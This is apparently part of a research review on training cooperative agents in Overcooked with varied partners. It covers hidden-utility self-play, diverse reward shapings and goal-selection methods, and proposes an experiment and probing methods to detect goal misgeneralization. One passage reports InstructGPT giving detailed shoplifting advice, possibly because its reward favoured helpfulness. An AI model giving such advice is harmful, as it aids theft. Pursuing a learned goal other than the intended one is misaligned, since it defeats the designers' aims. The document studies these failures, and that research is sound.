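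Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, object to populations in which every partner optimises the game's own reward. Their alternative is Hidden-Utility Self-Play, or HSP, whose agent scored highest with strangers in Hedayatian and colleagues' comparison of populations. Each HSP partner has a private reward function,

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{\top}w$$

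where φ records events such as picking up an onion or delivering soup, and the weights *w* set how much the partner values each event. The researchers draw the weights at random, train a partner on each resulting reward and discard partners who behave too much alike. The final agent trains with the partners that remain and with others who do pursue the game's reward. Its own reward is always the game's.

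A kitchen called Distant Tomato accepts both onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away, so every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onion soup. When the researchers paired the agent trained with this population with a scripted partner who keeps putting tomatoes in the pots, the agent added onions and ruined the soup. It scored 15.6, while the HSP agent scored 277.9. Nothing in the Fictitious Co-Play agent's training distinguished "make onion soup" from "make any soup that sells". The agent may also have lacked practice with tomatoes, so its failure isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

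The HSP agent's success is also ambiguous. Tomato soup earns reward in that kitchen, so adding a third tomato helps the partner, completes the partner's plan and increases the score. Separating these aims would require a partner who wants something that earns the agent nothing.

Another scripted partner comes closer to D. It keeps taking dishes and leaving them on counters, so it seems about to plate soup but never does. In Counter Circuit, agents from the four population methods scored between 53 and 79 with this partner. An agent that left plating to whoever was handling dishes would have scored 0, so these agents evidently could take over the job. But the dishes left on counters were still usable, and an agent might have seen the abandoned plating as an open role. The average scores are not enough to tell whether the agents were aiming for served soup or filling that role.

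### Partners who value different steps towards soup

Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, a paper listed at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, vary something between a partner's habits and its final aim. In Overcooked, the reward for delivering soup is sparse, meaning that an untrained agent may hardly ever earn it. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards for useful steps, which is known as reward shaping:

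$$R(s_t,a_t)=\mathrm{sparse}(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{k=1}^{F}w_k f_k$$

Each *f_k* is one of *F* features of the game, and *w_k* is its weight. Powell and colleagues use six features, each with a weight between 0 and 10: putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish, picking up soup, and being near the dishes, a pot or the soup. They give the analogy of self-driving cars from different companies, which all aim to reach a destination but may weigh speed and safety differently.

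They choose ten sets of weights, train a separate population with each set, and train one agent in each population to play well with all its members. At test time, the ten agents vote on every action. They try four ways to choose the weights. One draws them at random, and another, a stratified grid, spreads them evenly over the possible range. The other two use a language model or a small neural network that predicts which weights will lead to high scores.

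The table gives average sparse reward with test partners that came from ordinary training with random weights the agents hadn't encountered. The baseline, TrajeDi, trains partners to follow different trajectories, with the same shaping throughout.

| Kitchen | One TrajeDi agent | Ten TrajeDi agents voting | Random weights | Language model | Neural network | Stratified grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
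| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 104.1 | 123.2 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 69.7 |

The two best methods scored 62.2% to 119.2% more than a vote among ten TrajeDi agents. That is the fairest comparison, because voting alone raised TrajeDi's score to between 1.6 and 3.3 times that of a single agent. More varied weights weren't always better. The neural network chose the least varied weights of the four methods, but its agents did about as well as those from the stratified grid.

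Powell and colleagues relax the assumption that all partners value the steps towards soup equally, but every partner still earns reward for delivered soup, so making soup, helping and role-filling should still mostly coincide. Strong shaping could change this, because a partner that earns up to 10 points for each dish it picks up might keep picking up dishes when it should be serving soup, much like Yu and colleagues' scripted partner. Powell and colleagues report only rewards, so their results don't show how often this happened or what the agents were aiming for when it did.

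Voting also hides disagreement that could help to identify a goal. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person what to do when the models disagree. After D has thrown the onion away and the agent has brought a plate, a role-filling policy would stand still while a soup-making one would go for an onion. A majority vote picks the more common choice, but the disagreement would be a sign that training hadn't settled the goal. This sign can appear only if the group contains both kinds of policy, which is unlikely if every training run favours role-filling. Shah and colleagues also warn that requiring unanimous agreement may make a system too cautious.

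### Partners who want different things

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, go further and let partners pursue goals that earn the agent nothing. They also record which goals the agent attempts, as well as how much reward it earns. In their notation, the goals worth pursuing are

$$\mathcal{G}^{*}=\mathcal{G}^{\mathrm{ego}}\cap\left(\mathcal{G}^{\mathrm{teammates}}\cup\mathcal{G}^{\mathrm{solo}}\right)$$

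that is, goals that reward the agent and that it can achieve either alone or with a teammate who also wants them. This is why the agent in the revised onion-and-plate game needs time for both jobs. If it couldn't make soup alone, soup would be out of reach with D or E, and doing nothing would be as good as trying.

In one of their games, two players on a grid can each earn a reward of 1 by meeting at certain corner tiles, but a corner may reward one player and not the other. A tile in the centre pays 0.2 and needs no partner. The agent sees a noisy signal of what its partner wants. When no corner rewarded both players, the agent should have gone to the centre, but every method sometimes sent it to a corner where its partner had no reason to join it. An agent trained by a standard reinforcement learning method chose the centre less than 30% of the time.

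The rewards may partly explain this. An agent that waits at a corner for a partner who never comes loses only the 0.2 available in the centre, whereas an agent that goes to the centre when its partner would have come loses 0.8. Training therefore penalises too little cooperation more than too much.

A second game has apples, oranges and plums, and some fruit takes two players to collect. The standard agent and two agents designed to model their partners sometimes tried to collect fruit that earned them nothing. Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose a method called GRILL, which first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating other agents, then learns by reinforcement which goal to choose. In the fruit game, the GRILL agent chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, although it often worked alone when a more valuable shared goal was available.

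So agents can meet partners with different aims and still choose goals badly, even when they can see a signal of what the partner wants. Their choices also depend on the learning method. Adding a component that predicts the partner's actions raised GRILL's average return in the fruit game by only 5.5% when the signal was clear, but by 95.2% when it was very noisy and by 142.6% when the researchers removed the signal. An agent may therefore learn little from a population with partners like E if it can't work out what they want.

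### When the reward differs from what the designers want

An agent that makes soup while E waits for a plate has learned the goal that its reward specifies, but that may not be the goal its designers want. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, from the design objective, which they train the system on, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. When the ideal and design objectives differ, the reward itself is wrong.

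Varied partners can at most make the agent's behaviour match the reward. If the designers wanted a helpful kitchen assistant and used soup as a convenient measure, E should get the plate. But under a soup reward, helping lowers the average reward by *e* per game, so including more partners like E pushes the agent further from what the designers wanted. If the reward were instead given whenever the partner got what it wanted, helping would earn 1 and always making soup would earn 1 − *e*, so training with the same population would favour helping.

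Yu and colleagues want an agent that people find helpful, and they treat people's feedback as a more fundamental measure than the game's score, but they train the agent on the score. Their 60 volunteers ranked it as the most helpful agent in free play, so training on the score with biased partners can produce an agent that people find helpful. But three of the five kitchens offered only onion soup, and the other two also rewarded tomato soup. A person who wanted a tidy kitchen or a salad might have judged the agent differently.

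These two gaps can be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This would be goal misgeneralization if the model had trained mostly on harmless questions, where being informative never conflicted with being harmless, and so had learned to be informative. But its developers had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured the harmful answer. More varied training questions could correct the misgeneralization, but they would reinforce the harmful behaviour if the reward favoured it.

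The goal-learning argument therefore applies to alignment only with the added premise that the reward matches what the designers want in every situation the agent will meet. This is harder to guarantee when partners mislead or have unusual aims, because designers often choose a reward with ordinary partners in mind.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No published experiment appears to test whether partner variety changes the goal an agent learns, as opposed to its score, but existing studies contain the parts of such an experiment. *RecBayes* (2025) describes tests that vary the team alone, the task alone, and both together. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with familiar and new partners in familiar and new places. Taylor-Davies and colleagues recorded which goals their agents attempted. An experiment could combine these approaches in a version of Overcooked with a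 bin and ingredients for a second dish.

It would cross three partner conditions with two layout conditions, giving six ways to train an agent:

- one partner, many partners who all want soup and play sensibly, or many partners who include some like D and E;
- one fixed kitchen, or many generated kitchens.

In all six, the agent would earn reward only for soup. The two larger populations should have the same number of partners and the same range of skill, so that they differ only in whether some partners mislead or want something else. The single partner should be a copy of the agent, as in Jha and colleagues' work. A copy is also the fairest choice because one policy then has to learn every job.

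A seventh condition would control for state coverage. The agent would train in the fixed kitchen with a copy of itself, but its games would start from states saved while other agents played with the misleading partners, as in Gessler and colleagues' method. It would see kitchens with onions in the bin and abandoned lettuce on the counter without meeting the partners who left them there. If it did as well as an agent that had met those partners, wider coverage would be enough to explain the result.

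The share of misleading partners also matters. In the maze experiments, ordinary training sometimes failed unless about 10% of the levels separated the right goal from the proxy. If only 1% of partners were like D, a negative result might just mean that such partners were too rare. The experiment should therefore test several shares, perhaps 1%, 10% and 30%.

The test partners have to mislead in ways that the agent hasn't met. An agent that had trained with D could store a response such as "if the onion goes in the bin, fetch another" without learning that the goal is to make soup. A test partner could instead carry a plate to the wrong end of the kitchen, or put an onion on a shelf the agent can't reach. If some training partners wanted salad, some test partners should want a different dish. The test should also include ordinary strangers, to check that the agent can cooperate when its partner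 does nothing unusual.

Shah and colleagues suggest a broader version of this test. They would like to know what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when changed. For a population of cooking partners, researchers could list such features, including what the partners want, whether they finish the jobs they start, and what the serving area looks like, and then change them one at a time.

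### Scoring what the agent tried to do

Each test game would get one of three labels. If soup reaches the counter, the agent has reached the goal. If it doesn't, but the agent does nearly as well as possible at another aim, such as filling the open role, the game counts as competent pursuit of another goal. Anything else counts as incompetence.

Shah and colleagues held their examples to similar standards. The model had to do well in training and badly in the new situation, visibly keep its skills, and score almost as well as possible on some non-trivial task. The experiment should also check that each agent can make soup alone in the test kitchen, after a little tuning if necessary, so that researchers don't mistake a missing skill for a wrong goal.

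The researchers would need to draw up a short list of rival goals, including making soup, helping and role-filling, before looking at any results. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is an equilibrium strategy under some private reward function, so without such a list someone could invent a reward to explain almost any failure, including standing in a corner.

As an invented example, suppose that an agent plays 100 test games with partners like D. It makes soup in 20, brings only the item its partner appears to have left to it in 70, and gets stuck in 10. The share of failures that are goal misgeneralization is

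$$\frac{70}{70+10}=87.5\%$$

Suppose another agent makes soup in 20 games, fills the role in 10 and gets stuck in 70. Its average score is the same as the first agent's, but only 12.5% of its failures are goal misgeneralization. It probably needs more practice in unfamiliar states, whereas the first agent needs training situations where filling the role brings no reward.

These labels lose some information. If the agent goes back for a second onion and collides with D on the way, the game counts as incompetence, although the attempt suggests the agent was aiming for soup. Researchers could record attempts separately, as Taylor-Davies and colleagues do. They should also label helping E separately from role-filling, because designers who wanted a helpful agent might count that help as a success.

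A hundred games with one agent are not a hundred independent tests of its training. One training run might produce a role-filling agent and the next a soup-making one, and each would behave much the same way in every game. Taylor-Davies and colleagues repeated training 20 times for each method and tested each agent in 1,000 games per scenario. Training 20 times for each of seven conditions would take 140 runs.

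### What each position predicts

The positions differ most clearly in their predictions about test partners who want soup but mislead the agent in a new way.

| Position | One partner | Many sensible partners | Some misleading partners | One partner, wider states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many partners teach the shared goal | Pursues another goal | Makes soup | Makes soup | Little better than one partner |
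| Many partners teach a repertoire | Follows a fixed habit | Fills the usual role | Copes with familiar tricks, fails with new ones | Follows a fixed habit |
| Many partners widen state coverage | Gets stuck | Gets stuck less often | Usually makes soup | About as good as meeting misleading partners |
| Varied environments teach the task | Makes soup if layouts varied | The same, with little added by partners | The same, with little added by partners | Less useful than varied layouts |

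The agents that trained with many sensible partners are the best test of the goal-learning argument. The strongest form of the argument implies that these agents will notice that the onion is missing and fetch one. If they can make soup but bring a plate and stop, that form is wrong. Its defenders could reply that the partners weren't varied enough and point to the agents that met misleading partners. That would be a narrower claim, because it would depend on which partners an agent meets, not just on how many there are or how different they are.

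Jha and colleagues claim that varied layouts improve play with ordinary strangers, and the last row extends that claim to partners who mislead the agent. If varied layouts helped with ordinary strangers but not with misleading ones, the original claim would stand, but as a claim about cooperation rather than the goal. Crossing layouts with partners would also show whether each kind of variation helps more when the other is present. For example, an agent might learn to check the counter only if both the onion's destination and the counter's position vary.

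The results could also differ between partners like D and those like E. Training with both might teach an agent to look past an unfinished job but not to ignore a request for salad. Comparing the two sets of test games would show this, but finding out which kind of partner was responsible would require separate training populations.

### Looking inside the agent

When several goals call for the same action, an agent's internal state might reveal which one it has, even though its behaviour can't. Researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the game from the activity of the agent's network. One probe might predict whether the soup still lacks an onion, and another which job the partner seems to have taken. If the second probe worked well throughout the network and the first didn't, that would be an early sign of role-filling, before any partner had thrown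 an onion away.

But finding information with a probe wouldn't show that the agent uses it. The agent's input shows whether there is an onion on the counter, so a probe might detect this even in an untrained network. The problem is worse for an agent that also learns to predict the next state, as Zhang and colleagues' does. That training favors storing facts about the kitchen whether or not they affect the agent's actions. The researchers say they don't fully understand how the prediction task improves coordination.

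A probe on the part of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent that valued the end wall could have been misleading, because it could have found a "goal" that didn't control where the agent went.

To test whether information in the network affects the agent's behaviour, researchers have to change that information. They could pause a game just after D has dropped the onion in the bin and alter the network's activity so that the probe's output indicates an onion on the counter, without changing the kitchen. If the agent would otherwise have fetched an onion but now stops, that information probably affects its choice. Researchers would also need to check that a random change of the same size has less effect, since any large disturbance can change what a network does.

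GRILL would make such a test easier, because one part of the agent selects a goal from a fixed set and passes it to the part that chooses actions. Researchers could overwrite the selected goal and watch where the agent goes, which would show whether the selection controls its movements. But the selected goal might be only "collect that apple", so they would still have to find out why the agent selects it, by changing what the partner wants or what the agent can achieve alone.

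Even a successful change to "an onion is on the counter" wouldn't identify the agent's final aim. An agent that wants soup would use that information, but so would one that helps whoever is in the kitchen and knows that D wants soup. Distinguishing the two would require repeating the test with E, who wants salad, to see whether information about the missing onion still affects the agent.
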